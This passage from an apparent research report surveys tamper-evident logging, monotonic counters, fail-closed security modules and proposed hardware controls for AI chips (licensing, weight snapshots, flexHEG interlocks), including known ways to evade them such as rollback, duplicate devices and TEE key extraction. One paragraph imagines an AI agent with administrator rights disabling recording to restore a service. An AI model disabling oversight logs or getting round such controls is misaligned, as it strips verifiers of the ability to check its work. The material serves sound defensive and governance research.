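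Levin and colleagues met a similar problem in BitTorrent, a file-sharing network whose users sometimes gain by hiding which pieces of a file they have. If each user attests only to a list of pieces and its length, a user can acknowledge piece *a* to its sender with a list containing only *a*. After receiving *b* and *c* from two other users, they can show both senders a two-piece list of *b* and *c*. Each sender sees their own piece and a plausible count, but *a* is missing. Levin and colleagues fixed this by including the latest piece in every attestation, so that each piece needs its own counter value.

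### The exact guarantee

A sound counter fixes the order of everything a program submits to it, gives each entry a unique number, and lets a verifier confirm that it has seen the latest entry. It provides no evidence about events that nobody submitted.

If the recorder never logs the $45 payment, it binds the $21 payment to counter value 4 with the head 88. The trinket returns ⟨4, 4, nonce⟩ to a fresh query. Every check passes, as it would with outside witnesses, because the four attestations cover 1 to 4 without a gap, each head extends the one before, and no newer attestation exists.

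### Speed and wear

Most hardware counters are slow, and some wear out. Hartono and colleagues compiled figures for several types in 2024. A trusted platform module (TPM) is a security chip found in many computers. SGX is Intel's older TEE for individual programs. Replay-protected flash is a section of a memory card that keeps its own write counter. ROTE (Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) is a system that spreads its counters over several machines.

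| Counter | Time per increment | Increments before it reaches its limit | Entries per increment, at 100,000 a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGX | 80–250 ms | 1.05 million | 8,000–25,000 |
| TPM | About 25 ms | 300,000–1.4 million | 2,500 |
| Replay-protected flash | About 20 ms | 4.3 billion | 2,000 |
| ROTE, four servers | 1–3 ms | No limit | 100–300 |

Measured times vary widely. Brandenburger, Lorenz and colleagues measured an average of 60 ms for an SGX counter on Windows and cited reports of 35 to 95 ms for trusted counters on different hardware (*Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory*, 2017). The trinket that Levin and colleagues built on a smartcard in 2009 took 129 ms per entry with a shared key and 230 ms with a public-key signature.

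At 60 ms an increment, a counter can rise about 17 times a second. A log that receives 100,000 entries a second therefore has to cover 6,000 entries with each increment:

100,000 entries per second × 0.06 seconds = 6,000 entries

CRISP writes entries to disk immediately and raises the counter for the whole batch afterwards. Until the increment finishes, an attacker who crashes the machine can restore the state from before the batch, and the counter will match it. The next batch fills up in the meantime, so just before an increment finishes, almost 12,000 entries are unprotected. A program that needs its entries protected before it continues, for example before it confirms a payment, can use CRISP to wait until the counter has caught up.

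Wear limits some counters more than speed does. At the rates in the table, a TPM counter in continuous use would reach its limit in 2 to 10 hours, and an SGX counter in one to three days. To make an SGX counter's 1.05 million increments last five years, the recorder could use one only every 150 seconds, so at 100,000 entries a second, each batch would contain 15 million entries. Replay-protected flash would take 2.7 years of continuous use to reach its limit of 4.3 billion, which is the largest number that fits in 32 bits, but the memory itself might fail sooner.

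Most servers can't use SGX counters. Intel removed them from all Linux systems with version 2.9 of its development kit, and its server hardware never had the component that provides them. Its support page still lists them for Windows 10. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues, 2025) reports that Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV, the TEEs that now protect whole virtual machines, have no trusted counters either. A recorder in a modern data centre therefore needs another source for its counter, and Intel notes that some cloud providers use the TPM.

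A faster alternative is to put the counter in the network card. *TNIC* (Giantsidi, Pritzi and colleagues, 2025) describes a card that numbers and authenticates each message it sends. The receiving card accepts a message only if it carries the next expected number, so it detects missing, repeated or out-of-order messages. Systems built on the card handled up to six times as many operations as versions that relied on the processor's trusted execution environment (TEE).

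Putting the counter in the network card also helps completeness, because a program can skip calling a smartcard but cannot send a message through this card without using up a number. The program could still send the message through a different card, and work that produces no network traffic uses no numbers.

### Crashes that look like attacks

Suppose the recorder raises the counter from 5 to 6 and the power fails before it saves the sixth payment. After the restart, the file is at 5 and the counter is at 6. A malicious administrator who restored the previous file would leave the same mismatch. Brandenburger and colleagues warn that the program may therefore report an attack when the server is honest.

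Saving the file before raising the counter lets the recorder tell the two cases apart. If the power fails in between, the file records 6 while the counter is still at 5. A restored old file can never be ahead of the counter, so the recorder can safely attribute the mismatch to a crash and finish the increment. *Nimble* (Angel, Basu and colleagues) uses this order for a cloud service described below. However, an operator can swap in the previous file without detection until the increment finishes, so nobody should act on the sixth payment before then.

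In TrInc, the trinket instead keeps a short list of its latest attestations, perhaps ten, so that a program can fetch any it failed to save. An attacker might try to get a second attestation for the same number by cutting the trinket's power after it has stored an attestation but before it has raised the counter. When the trinket restarts, it prevents this by deleting any stored attestation for a number above the counter's current value.

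### Counters spread over several machines

ROTE avoids slow memory chips by having a group of processors track each other's counter values. Matetic and colleagues show that an attacker can break the protection only by resetting every participating machine to its initial state.

Nimble, published in 2023, uses a similar idea. Small programs called endorsers run in TEEs on several machines, and each holds the latest entry of a customer's log in protected memory. To check that its data is current, the customer sends a nonce, and the endorsers sign it together with that entry. The customer accepts the answer only if enough endorsers have signed. Nimble handled 50,000 requests a second in about 3 ms each with its fastest storage, and about 3,000 writes a second at 30 ms each with a cloud database in several locations. Angel and colleagues produced a computer-checked proof of the core protocol.

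When a group of machines keeps the counter, the rules for restarting a machine are important. Suppose there are five machines, and any three can confirm the counter's value. Machines A, B and C confirm that it has risen from 5 to 6, but D and E have not heard. If an attacker restores C to its earlier state, C, D and E will all report 5, and a verifier who asks those three will see a majority for the old value. Restoring one machine is enough because C is the only member of both groups of three.

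Nimble's endorsers avoid this by keeping the latest entry only in memory. An endorser that restarts loses that entry, so it cannot report an old one. A separate procedure adds replacements to the group. Chockler and Gotsman study the broader problem of building reliable storage from machines, some of which an attacker can roll back.

Brandenburger and colleagues rely on the service's clients to detect when a server returns to an older state. Each client keeps a small summary of the last state it saw, so a client that has seen a newer state can detect the mismatch. This takes far less time than using a hardware counter, but the rollback goes undetected until such a client contacts the service again.

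A group of machines gives less assurance if one company owns them all, because that company can restart them together. Spreading the machines among organisations that would not cooperate in a rollback would help, and outside witnesses can also guard against rollback without special hardware.

### Replacing, resetting or duplicating the device

An operator who cannot lower a counter can try to start a new one. SGX had no command for lowering a counter, but as *SvTPM* (2019) describes, a program could destroy one and create another, which started over under a new identifier. The trinket prevents confusion between old and new counters with a master counter that rises by one each time someone creates a counter. Its value becomes the new counter's permanent name, so no counter can take the name of a deleted one.

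This helps only if the verifier checks the name. Chun and colleagues treat the device's key and the log's identifier as part of the recorded machine's identity, and tell verifiers to accept no others. Otherwise, an operator could buy two genuine trinkets, use one to record all five payments for the bank, and use the other to record only four for the auditor. Every attestation from both trinkets would be valid. For the same reason, Hartono and colleagues assume that someone trustworthy links the counter device to its recorder at the start, which makes a later replacement detectable.

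Devices fail and wear out, so verifiers need a procedure for replacing them. While the old device still works, it can sign a final status report, and the new device can bind that report to its first value. If the old device has already failed, nobody can prove what its last value was. Entries after the last attestation the verifier received may be missing, so the verifier has to treat that period as a gap.

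Moving a program to another computer raises a similar difficulty, because the counter stays on the old one. The system in *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (2025) transfers the old counter's value as an offset and adds it to a new counter that starts at zero. If the old counter had reached 5,000 and the new one stands at 12, the program treats the value as 5,012.

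An operator might also run two copies of the recorder at once from the same saved state. Both pass the startup check because the counter matches. When the first copy raises the counter from 5 to 6, the second will detect the change only if it checks that the counter is still 5 before writing its next entry. Fernandez and Brito (2023) instead require each copy to hold a temporary licence, which limits how many can run.

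### Rolling back for good reasons

Administrators often have honest reasons to restore an earlier state. If version 7 of the payment software crashes on startup, they will want version 6 back. A recorder that accepts only forward steps would treat the rollback as an attack.

REBOUND, a system by Burke and colleagues, permits such rollbacks. A separate monitor handles every change to the protected software and data. When an administrator asks for version 6, the monitor checks the request against a policy, restores the old contents and seals them as a new state, so the counter still goes up. Its log records who ordered the rollback and why. The policy can also bar a version permanently, for example because it has a known security flaw. In tests on a system for building and releasing software, REBOUND added less than a second to simple jobs and less than 5% to complex ones.

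The monitor writes this log itself because Burke and colleagues do not trust the application to report its own actions. The log can cover only changes that pass through the monitor.

### Physical attacks

All these guarantees fail if someone can extract the device's signing key or alter its counter. In 2007, Chun and colleagues considered physical attacks on tamper-resistant hardware too expensive to worry about in most situations. But Angel and colleagues note that current TEEs from Intel, AMD and Amazon cannot protect against someone with physical access, because their makers gave up some memory protection for speed.

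In autumn 2025, two groups of researchers demonstrated such attacks, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, using inexpensive equipment placed between a processor and its memory to defeat TEEs from Intel and AMD. The TEE.fail researchers obtained secret keys, including some that Intel machines use to sign attestations. An operator with such a key could claim to be running an approved recorder while running a different program. If the counter relied on the same TEE, the operator could also forge its reports. Both companies responded that they do not design these products to resist physical attacks of this kind.

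That position is easier to accept for a cloud customer worried about remote intruders than for an inspector checking an AI company's own data centre, where the company has unlimited access to the machines. A separate chip such as a TPM keeps its counter and key away from the main memory, so these two attacks do not reach them directly. But an attacker who controls the recorder can still choose what it submits to the chip. TNIC also assumes that the card's manufacturer, supply chain and physical package can be trusted. An inspector could put the recorder in a sealed enclosure and examine it for tampering, or keep the counter on a machine outside the company's control. AI chips that meter their own work have the same weakness, because their owners can open them too.

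## What happens if an action must wait until it has been recorded?

A hardware counter protects an entry only once the recorder has submitted it, and most computers let the action go ahead before then. An intruder who takes over the machine during that interval can remove the entry. Designers can shorten the interval or make the action wait until its entry is protected. If the action must wait, however, a fault in the recorder can stop the work.

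Much of the evidence comes from Linux. A program must make a system call, which is a request to the kernel (the core of the operating system), to open a file, start another program or use the network. For each call that the administrator has chosen to log, the kernel puts an entry in a queue in memory. A separate program later takes the entry from the queue and writes it to disk, sends it to a server or seals it with a key. The forward-secure schemes described earlier protect an entry only after it is sealed. If an intruder removes the entry from the queue before then, the sealing program never receives it, and the log still passes verification.

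### How long entries stay unprotected

The queue exists because sending entries one at a time is slow. *HARDLOG* (Ahmad, Lee and Peinado) found that, over a USB 3.0 connection, a single 512-byte block took 90 microseconds to send, while 2,000 blocks sent together took about 2 microseconds each. At 90 microseconds per entry, a machine could send about 11,000 entries a second, but a busy one can produce hundreds of thousands.

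Paccagnella, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *Logging to the Danger Zone*, found that an event took 25 to 250 milliseconds to reach the protected log. They staged a realistic break-in that generated 176 entries and showed that an attacker could remove such entries from the queue after the events had happened. Hoang, Wu and Yuan, in *Faster Yet Safer*, add that this delay grows with the load on the machine, so a burst of activity gives an intruder more time.

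Later measurements by Mishra and Sekar, in *Sealing the Window*, were worse. Under heavy load, auditd, the standard Linux logging program, and sysdig, another common tool, both took between 1 and 10 seconds to write an entry. The researchers also timed 15 recent attacks that give an ordinary user full control of a Linux machine. The three fastest took 8, 10 and 15 milliseconds to gain control and stop the logger, so they could finish long before either tool recorded them.

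A third logger, eAudit, had the opposite problem. It held entries for roughly 100 milliseconds under heavy load but for about 10 seconds on a nearly idle machine, and occasionally for close to 100 seconds. An administrator who tested it only under heavy load would have missed the longer delays. Each processor core collected its own entries and passed them on only when that core handled another system call. On a quiet machine, some cores went long periods without handling one, so their last entries were delayed.

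### Sealing entries inside the kernel

Paccagnella and colleagues responded with KennyLoggings, whose readable tags Nitro's developers later criticised. It moves the sealing step into the kernel. After carrying out a system call, the kernel generates the entry and computes a MAC for it before queuing it. Each entry has a forward-secure key, so an intruder who then gains control cannot alter the entry unnoticed, though truncation remains possible. *Logging to the Danger Zone* calls this property synchronous integrity, meaning that an entry becomes tamper-evident as soon as its event occurs.

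Sealing adds about 340 nanoseconds to each logged call, and programs that generate many entries ran 8% to 11% slower. But entries must be sealed one at a time, because each key depends on the one before. In a test that repeatedly read a single byte, KennyLoggings slowed the call by 20% at the low end and by 48% when more threads were competing.

Hoang and colleagues built two faster versions, QuickLog and QuickLog2. KennyLoggings prepares 200,000 keys in advance, which take up 3.2 MB of kernel memory. This gives an attacker more secrets to steal through side channels such as timing. QuickLog2 needs only 48 bytes of secret material. It also uses one running tag instead of separate ones, which saves storage and defends against truncation. Sealing a 256-byte entry took 205 nanoseconds, compared with 362 for KennyLoggings.

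These results depended heavily on the workload. When Mishra and Sekar ran both systems on busier machines, programs took six to ten times as long on one processor core and about 30 times as long on eight. Auditd, on which both systems are built, accounted for only a small part of the slowdown. Mishra and Sekar reproduced overheads of around 10% with the lighter workloads of the original papers. In one of those tests, a database produced 4,000 events a second, far fewer than a heavily used one would.

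Zhao and colleagues' tests of Nitro showed that overload also causes omissions. Machines running QuickLog2, one of the loggers they compared with Nitro, often crashed during a simulation of a mail server.

Even when nothing overflows, sealing only makes a deletion detectable. An investigator would know that someone had removed entries, but not what the intruder did, which weakness they used or which files they touched. Mishra and Sekar point out that the machine's owner would then have to assume the worst about everything on it. As with hardware counters, an ordinary crash can also look like an attack, here because it destroys tags and entries still in memory. Ahmad and colleagues consider such false alarms a serious weakness of tamper-evident logs.

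### Storing the entry before the action

The evidence is preserved only if the action waits until its entry has reached a place the intruder can't alter. Such an entry describes an attempt, since nobody yet knows whether the action will succeed. If the power fails after the entry is stored but before the action starts, the log contains an action that never happened. For completeness, this is a safer error than a missing entry, because a second entry giving the result can correct it, whereas nothing in the log can correct an omission.

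HardLog, a system that Ahmad and colleagues published in 2022, makes only the most important system calls wait until they have been recorded. It sends log entries over USB to a separate audit device, which the researchers built from a $60 computer board and a $60 drive. The device appends each new entry and doesn't change or delete existing ones unless the administrator sends a signed command. It is designed with enough backup power to save the entries in its memory if someone unplugs it.

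HardLog treats 11 system calls as critical. These start programs, change permissions or let one program control another, and attackers mostly rely on them to run their own code. HardLog holds each critical call until the device confirms that it has received the call's log entry and all earlier entries still in the queue. The other 33 logged calls, such as those that read a file or send data over a network, go ahead immediately while their entries wait in the queue.

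HardLog limits that wait by limiting the size of the queue. In the worst case, an entry arrives just after the machine has started to send a full batch, so it has to wait for that batch and then for its own:

longest delay = 2 × time to send a full queue + a small constant

A full 1 MB queue took about 6 milliseconds to send, so the longest delay should be slightly over 12 milliseconds. In a test, a program made system calls as fast as possible on all 12 of the processor's logical cores, and the delay never reached 15 milliseconds in 1,000 runs. With a 10 MB queue, the delay rose to 83 milliseconds. These limits hold only because HardLog gives the sending program priority over everything else on the machine, so that an intruder cannot delay it by keeping the processor busy.

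Across eight common applications, HardLog slowed the machine by an average of 6.3%, compared with 9.5% for auditd, which does not protect its logs from tampering. The average slowdown was low because critical calls are rare. Seven of the applications made fewer than 20 a second. GNU Octave, a mathematics program, made 73 and ran slower under HardLog than under auditd. Redis, a database that makes a very large number of ordinary calls, slowed by 48%, far more than the average.

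### The last few milliseconds

The strongest criticism of HardLog came from a team that includes all three of its developers. *Rethinking System Audit Architectures for High Event Coverage and Synchronous Log Availability* (Gandhi, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) showed that a simple test program could alter log memory in about 5 milliseconds. That is well within HardLog's 15-millisecond limit, so an intruder could still delete the latest entries for non-critical calls.

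How much this matters depends on how the intruder takes control. If they use a critical call, HardLog has already stored everything up to that point. If they use an ordinary call, they can erase at most the last 15 milliseconds. Ahmad and colleagues had argued that most of the evidence would survive because break-ins usually take hundreds of milliseconds. Mishra and Sekar weaken that argument by timing attacks that took only 8 to 15 milliseconds. However, starting the attack program would normally be a critical call, so HardLog would have kept that entry.

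Gandhi and colleagues also found a larger gap, unrelated to speed. They collected 164 published programs that attack the Linux kernel, listed the system calls in each one and compared them with seven widely used sets of logging rules.

| Source of the logging rules | Average share of an attack's calls logged | Attacks with no calls logged, out of 164 |
|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attack methods | 14.7% | 60 |
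| US defence contractors' manual (NISPOM) | 12.4% | 77 |
| Payment card standard (PCI DSS) | 10.0% | 122 |
| Operating-system protection profile (OSPP) | 9.8% | 77 |
| Security guide for Red Hat Linux (STIG) | 9.8% | 77 |
| Microsoft Defender for Linux | 10.2% | 80 |
| Academic papers, including HardLog's | 15.4% | 11 |

None of the attack programs had been written to avoid logging. A company could keep every log entry the payment card rules require and still have no trace of 122 of these attacks, because the rules cover too few kinds of event.

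The survey is limited because the researchers read the system calls from the programs' code instead of running the programs under each set of rules, and they describe their sample of 164 as small. A low percentage isn't necessarily a failure, since one well-chosen entry can reveal an attack. The last column is better evidence, because an investigator can learn nothing from an attack that left no entries.

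### Making every call wait

The 164 programs used 146 different system calls, so Gandhi and colleagues concluded that a logger has to record all of them. Auditd can be set to do this, but doing so slowed the Memcached database by 261%. Their system, OmniLog, records every call and stores each entry before the call runs.

OmniLog keeps the wait short by using protected memory instead of an external device. A small monitor runs with more authority than the operating system, which cannot read or change the monitor's memory. For each system call, the kernel writes a compact entry and passes it to the monitor. The kernel carries out the call only after the monitor has copied the entry and returned control. Logging an entry this way takes about a microsecond on an ordinary PC processor. A second protected program later moves the entries to a drive that the operating system cannot access. If an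 intruder tries to shut the machine down to destroy the entries still in memory, the monitor intercepts the command and saves them first.

OmniLog slowed eight applications by an average of 3.2% on an Arm processor and 3.6% on an Intel one. Auditd with the same rules slowed them by about 29% on both. An OmniLog entry for a simple call takes 68 bytes, compared with auditd's 348, but recording everything in a test of the SQLite database still produced 5.9 GB of entries. The academic rules, which ignore the calls that SQLite uses most, produced 11 MB. SQLite also slowed down the most, from more than 550,000 calls a second on each core without logging to about 295,000 with OmniLog.

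Newer systems have mostly tried to shorten the interval without making programs wait for storage. OmniLog needs a modified kernel and control over hardware features that cloud customers don't usually have. Nitro (2025) and Mishra and Sekar's WinSeal both run on unmodified Linux kernels. WinSeal sends entries to a remote server, usually within 0.7 to 5 milliseconds and always within 10 in its developers' tests. It can also seal entries. It assigns only their sequence numbers one at a time, and each number determines that entry's key. Separate cores then compute the tags in parallel. If the machine loses an entry, the later ones can still be verified.

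| System | What must happen before the program continues | How long an intruder could delete the entry | Reported slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| KennyLoggings | The kernel seals the entry | Until another program has stored it safely | 8–11% on log-heavy programs |
| HardLog, critical calls | The audit device receives the entry | Not at all | 6.3% on average for both kinds of call |
| HardLog, other logged calls | The entry joins the queue | Up to 15 ms | |
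| OmniLog | Protected memory receives the entry | Not at all | 3.2–3.6% on average |
| WinSeal, with sealing | The kernel seals the entry | Usually 0.7–5 ms | 15% on demanding workloads |

The slowdowns come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the systems. WinSeal's figures also depend on a constant, fast connection to the server. During a network outage, entries accumulate on the machine, where an intruder can delete them, though the seals would reveal the deletion.

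All of these systems protect an honest operator from an intruder. HardLog and OmniLog trust the operating system to generate correct entries until someone takes it over, so a dishonest operator could modify the kernel to omit entries.

### When the store is full

If an action must wait for its record, the designer must decide what happens when the record cannot be made. A fail-closed system stops working, while a fail-open system continues without recording. HardLog and OmniLog both fail closed. If HardLog's device runs out of space, the computer blocks any program that makes a logged call until the administrator has collected the old entries. OmniLog's computer halts in the same situation. In both cases, software on the recorded machine enforces the rule, and HardLog's developers accept that a compromised computer could ignore it.

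A hardware security module, which stores secret keys and uses them on request without revealing them, can enforce the rule itself. In the payment example, the bank might accept only instructions signed with a key inside the module. The agent would then need the module for every payment, and the module could withhold its signature until the payment instruction had been recorded.

Yubico's YubiHSM 2, a small USB device, has room for 62 log entries. In a mode called Force Audit, it stops carrying out operations when the log is full and resumes only after someone reads the entries and tells the device which ones they have collected. If the agent makes one payment a minute and the auditor collects the log every hour, the payments alone take up 60 entries, and logging in adds more.

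An administrator can turn Force Audit on or off, or lock the setting until a factory reset, which also erases the keys. An operator who reset the device to avoid being recorded could no longer sign with the key the bank recognises, so the bank would notice.

The module cannot refuse every event when its log store is full, because an auditor has to log in to empty the store and a power cut can restart the device at any time. It therefore allows power-ups and authentications that it has no room to log, and keeps a separate count of each. An auditor who finds a count of three unlogged authentications knows that there were three logins, but not who logged in or when.

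Larger modules offer similar protection. Thales's Luna modules normally pass their entries to a disk on the host computer. If the disk fills up, they store entries in their own memory, and once that is full too, ordinary cryptographic commands fail. This gives the operator much more time to fix a problem than a 62-entry log would. Entrust's nShield modules sign their entries and send them to a log server over UDP, a network protocol that does not confirm delivery. Entries can be lost on the way, so the auditor also has to check the received entries for gaps.

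On all three products, administrators can choose which operations the module logs. A module that fails closed refuses only the operations it is set to log, so an auditor needs to check these settings as well as the entries. A YubiHSM 2 entry identifies the command, the key and the result, but not the text that the module signed. The log would therefore show that the agent signed five instructions, but not that one of them was for $45.

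### What standards and operating systems allow

Few rules require systems to fail closed. In SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US standards agency NIST, control AU-5 covers logging failures. AU-5 requires an organisation to alert named staff within a set time and to take further action, but lets the organisation choose the action. NIST's examples include shutting the system down, overwriting the oldest records and no longer generating records. A system that keeps running without recording its actions can therefore comply if the named staff are alerted in time.

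An optional addition, AU-5(4), comes closer to a fail-closed rule. It calls for a full or partial shutdown, or a reduced service, when logging fails, unless another means of logging is available. NIST does not include it in any of its three standard sets of controls, even the one for high-impact systems. An agreement on AI data centres that required only compliance with AU-5 would leave the operator to make the most important decision, which is what to do when logging fails.

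Linux lets administrators choose what happens when logging fails. If auditd's disk fills up, auditd can ignore the problem, send a warning, stop writing entries, switch the machine to single-user mode or shut it down. A separate setting determines whether the kernel stays silent, prints a message or deliberately crashes when entries are lost before they reach auditd. An administrator can also lock the logging rules until the next restart. Windows has a policy, off by default, that shuts the computer down if it cannot record security events. After that, only administrators can log in until one of them has dealt with the problem.

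These settings help an honest administrator ensure that an intruder's actions leave a record. They give an outside verifier much less assurance, because the operator's own staff can change them. Locking the settings until the next restart offers little protection against someone who can restart the machine.

### The price of refusing

A fail-closed recorder adds another way for the system to fail. If the payment agent signs once a second, a YubiHSM 2 with an empty log store can keep signing for about a minute after its log collector fails. Payments then stop, even if the keys, the module and the agent all still work. The operator can collect entries more often or run a second collector, but must then maintain the collectors as carefully as the payment system.

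Anyone who can generate log entries may also be able to stop the system by filling the log device. Ahmad and colleagues estimate that an office computer produces up to 1 GB of log entries a day, so a 64 GB device would last about two months. But in their tests, Memcached generated 487,000 entries a second. At 300 bytes each, these would fill the same device in just over seven minutes. An intruder with an ordinary user account could therefore cause an outage without gaining any further control. The researchers suggest limiting how many logged events each program can generate, based on its normal behaviour, but they did not build this.

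Discarding entries when the log is overloaded avoids the outage but gives the intruder a way to hide. Mishra and Sekar acknowledge that someone could overload WinSeal until it loses entries, and they let the administrator decide whether a missing entry counts as an attack. HardLog makes programs wait instead, so it loses no entries. An intruder who floods the log can therefore stop a fail-closed system or create gaps in a fail-open one. Which is worse depends on what the system is used for. A hospital would probably prefer a gap in its records to losing access to patients' files, while a bank might prefer a delayed payment to an unrecorded one.

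When a full log stops an important service, the quickest repair is to let the service run without recording its actions, and this temporary exception can easily become permanent. An AI agent with administrator rights and instructions to restore the service could make the same change. An intruder could also cause an outage and wait for the staff to turn recording off.

Fixing the setting in hardware removes that option, even in a real emergency. A less drastic approach is to require a second organisation's approval for any unrecorded period and to log the start and end of that period elsewhere. The operator can also reduce the number of outages by failing closed only for the actions that matter most, much as HardLog makes only 11 calls wait. When the log is full, the payment agent might still be able to read account balances but not send money.

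### What the refusal guarantees

When only the device can perform an operation, a fail-closed rule makes it refuse any operation it cannot record. The rule also limits how many operations the operator can hide. Suppose the auditor has collected every entry up to number 500 from a YubiHSM 2 and then loses contact. The operator can carry out at most 62 more logged operations before the module stops, and destroying the module would erase only those entries. A heartbeat limits how long an omission can stay hidden, but a machine can do a great deal of work in three minutes. The module instead limits the number of operations, and the operator cannot get around that limit by cutting off the auditor, because the module will stop if its entries are not collected.

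This works only if the auditor alone can mark entries as collected. If the operator's staff could do it, they could empty the store and discard the entries. The auditor would still see a gap in the numbering but could not recover the missing entries. The signing key must also exist only in the one module. An operator with a copy in a second module could turn off logging there and sign any number of payments, with signatures identical to those from the first.

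Browsers apply the same principle as recipients when they refuse unlogged certificates, and a fail-closed AI chip would apply it to computation. In each case, the rule works only to the extent that the action requires the device enforcing it. If the bank also accepted payments authorised by a password, the agent could send the $45 that way, and the module's log would still be complete and correct.

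## Could AI chips refuse to compute when logging stops?

Engineers could probably build AI chips that refuse to compute when logging stops, but the proposals are still designs. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) reviewed 20 ways of governing AI hardware and judged that metering, licensing and switching off chips on a regulator's behalf were technically plausible but had no working prototypes. Some of the components are already on sale, including chips that run only signed firmware (the low-level software built into a device).

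A chip that refused unlogged work would play the part in a company's own data centre that browsers play in Certificate Transparency.

### Snapshots that need a receipt

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes an early version of the idea, as part of a way for governments to check compliance with agreed rules on training large AI models. Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and a large model's weights are spread over many chips. At random moments, each chip's firmware would freeze the chip, copy the weights in its memory and compute a hash of them. The operator would keep the copy, and the hash would go either into memory that only the firmware can write to or to a server that the verifier trusts. If the hash went to the server, the chip would have to wait for the server to acknowledge receipt before resuming.

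The moments have to be random because an operator who knew the schedule could swap in harmless weights just beforehand. An inspector who later finds a hash can demand the matching weights, along with the data, settings and intermediate results that produced them. The inspector would then test whether that training could have led to those weights.

The snapshots only sample the chip's activity. In Shavit's worked example, each chip takes one every ten days on average, so a given chip has about a 95% chance of taking at least one in 30 days. A short job could easily leave no trace, but a long job on thousands of chips would appear in many snapshots. To have a 90% chance of catching a training run of about 10²⁵ operations within 30 days, inspectors would need to check 771 chips a year from an owner with 100,000. For a run the size of GPT-3's, OpenAI's 2020 language model, they would need to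 check about 24,300.

Rare snapshots also make the chip slow to react when logging stops. If an operator with 10,000 chips cut the link to the server, each chip would run for another ten days on average before its next snapshot froze it. The first chip would freeze after about a minute and a half, which would stall a training run whose chips wait for each other at every step. But the operator could restart the run without the frozen chips, and would lose only about 950 chips on the first day.

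Shavit also found no straightforward way for a chip to distinguish training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. Some chips would therefore need exemptions, and the guarantee would cover only chips that the operator allowed the verifier to monitor.

### How a chip licence works

Licensing makes the chip stop by default. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, divide a licensing system into a licence, a meter that counts the chip's work and a throttle that limits the chip when the licence runs out. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, shows how these could fit into a firmware update:

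1. The owner sends the regulator the chip's device number.
2. The regulator signs a small file that contains the device number, a licence number and an allowance, such as 10¹⁵ clock cycles.
3. The chip checks the signature, confirms that the device number is its own, and checks that the licence number is higher than any it has used before.
4. The chip stores the licence number in protected memory and adds the allowance to its meter.
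5. The meter counts down while the chip runs. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence.

A clock cycle is one tick of the chip's internal clock. At two billion ticks a second, this licence would last just under six days.

Like the monotonic counters described earlier, the stored licence number must never go down, or the owner could use one licence twice. Petrie suggests storing it in fuses that the chip can blow but not restore, and warns that a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If each licence used one fuse, a chip with 100 spare fuses and a five-year life would need licences that lasted at least 18 days. A chip without suitable memory could instead send a fresh random number with each request and accept only a licence for that number.

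The meter could measure running time, energy, clock cycles, arithmetic operations or data moved to and from memory. Petrie prefers clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they track running time closely. A meter that counted only floating-point operations, the usual measure of AI training, would miss training done in whole-number arithmetic. Using several meters makes tampering harder, since the chip can compare them and cancel the rest of its allowance if their readings differ.

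The throttle could slow the chip instead of stopping it. Ansari describes a RAND proposal in which a chip without a licence runs at 1% of its normal performance. This would be less disruptive for an owner whose licence arrived late, but a large operator could still do a lot of computing. At 1% of normal performance, 10,000 chips that can each normally perform 10¹⁵ operations a second could still perform about 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations in a year, ten times what GPT-3's training took. A throttled chip would therefore still need to keep a log.

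### Making renewal depend on the log

A licence limits how much a chip can do, but it doesn't require the owner to report anything. The regulator could add that requirement by refusing to renew a licence until the owner has delivered the log.

Three published proposals come close to this, but none makes licence renewal depend on a log with no missing entries. Petrie and Aarne's *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a report on a design called flexHEG, suggests that new licences could be "contingent on auditors having received evidence" that the chips had followed the rules. Petrie's firmware design would let regulators stop owners from stockpiling licences by demanding proof that a chip had used its old ones before issuing more. In Shavit's proposal, a server has to acknowledge each snapshot. The procedure below is an inference from these proposals.

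At each renewal, the chip would send its log entries, the log head and a signed reading from its meter. After the usual checks for gaps and altered entries, the verifier would add up the work described in the entries and compare the total with the meter reading. If the meter showed 100 units of work and the entries accounted for 92, the operator would have to explain the other 8.

Comparing the log with the meter can reveal omissions that a tamper-evident log alone would not. When the payment recorder skipped the $45 payment, nothing else in its log was out of place. A chip that left a training job out of its log would still have used up allowance, so the log's total would no longer match the meter. The first flexHEG report, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* by Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), calls a similar method "compute accounting". A developer shows that it has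 not done a forbidden training run by accounting for every workload and showing that they add up to the full capacity of its data centres.

In Petrie's firmware design, a chip that loses power also loses whatever remains of its allowance. An operator could do unlogged work, cut the power and claim that the chip had lost the allowance unused. To prevent this, the chip would have to keep a running total of its work in protected memory that survives a power cut.

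A log can account for every operation and still describe the work falsely. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a developer who says that 80% of a data centre is serving users and 20% is training, when all of it is working on one large training run. Every operation would have an entry, but most of the entries would be false. Detecting that requires a recorder that can examine the work itself.

### The flexHEG design

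The flexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee) reports, which the UK research agency ARIA commissioned, propose such a recorder. The design puts a small, separate computer called a guarantee processor beside the AI chip and seals both in an enclosure that reacts to tampering. The processor's design would be open so that rival states could inspect it for hidden functions.

In the strongest version, the guarantee processor controls an "interlock", a component through which all data and instructions must pass to reach the chip. The processor can record or block what the chip receives without relying on the operator's software. It can also encrypt data leaving the chip so that only approved chips can read it. Before joining a cluster, each guarantee processor might need permission from an outside authority to communicate with the others. The authority would then know the size of every cluster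 before work began.

Petrie and Aarne suggest that a modified network card could serve as the interlock on existing types of chip. This would be quicker than redesigning the chip, but a network card carries only traffic to the wider network. Work that stayed within one server or rack could bypass the interlock unless the card also read the chip's memory.

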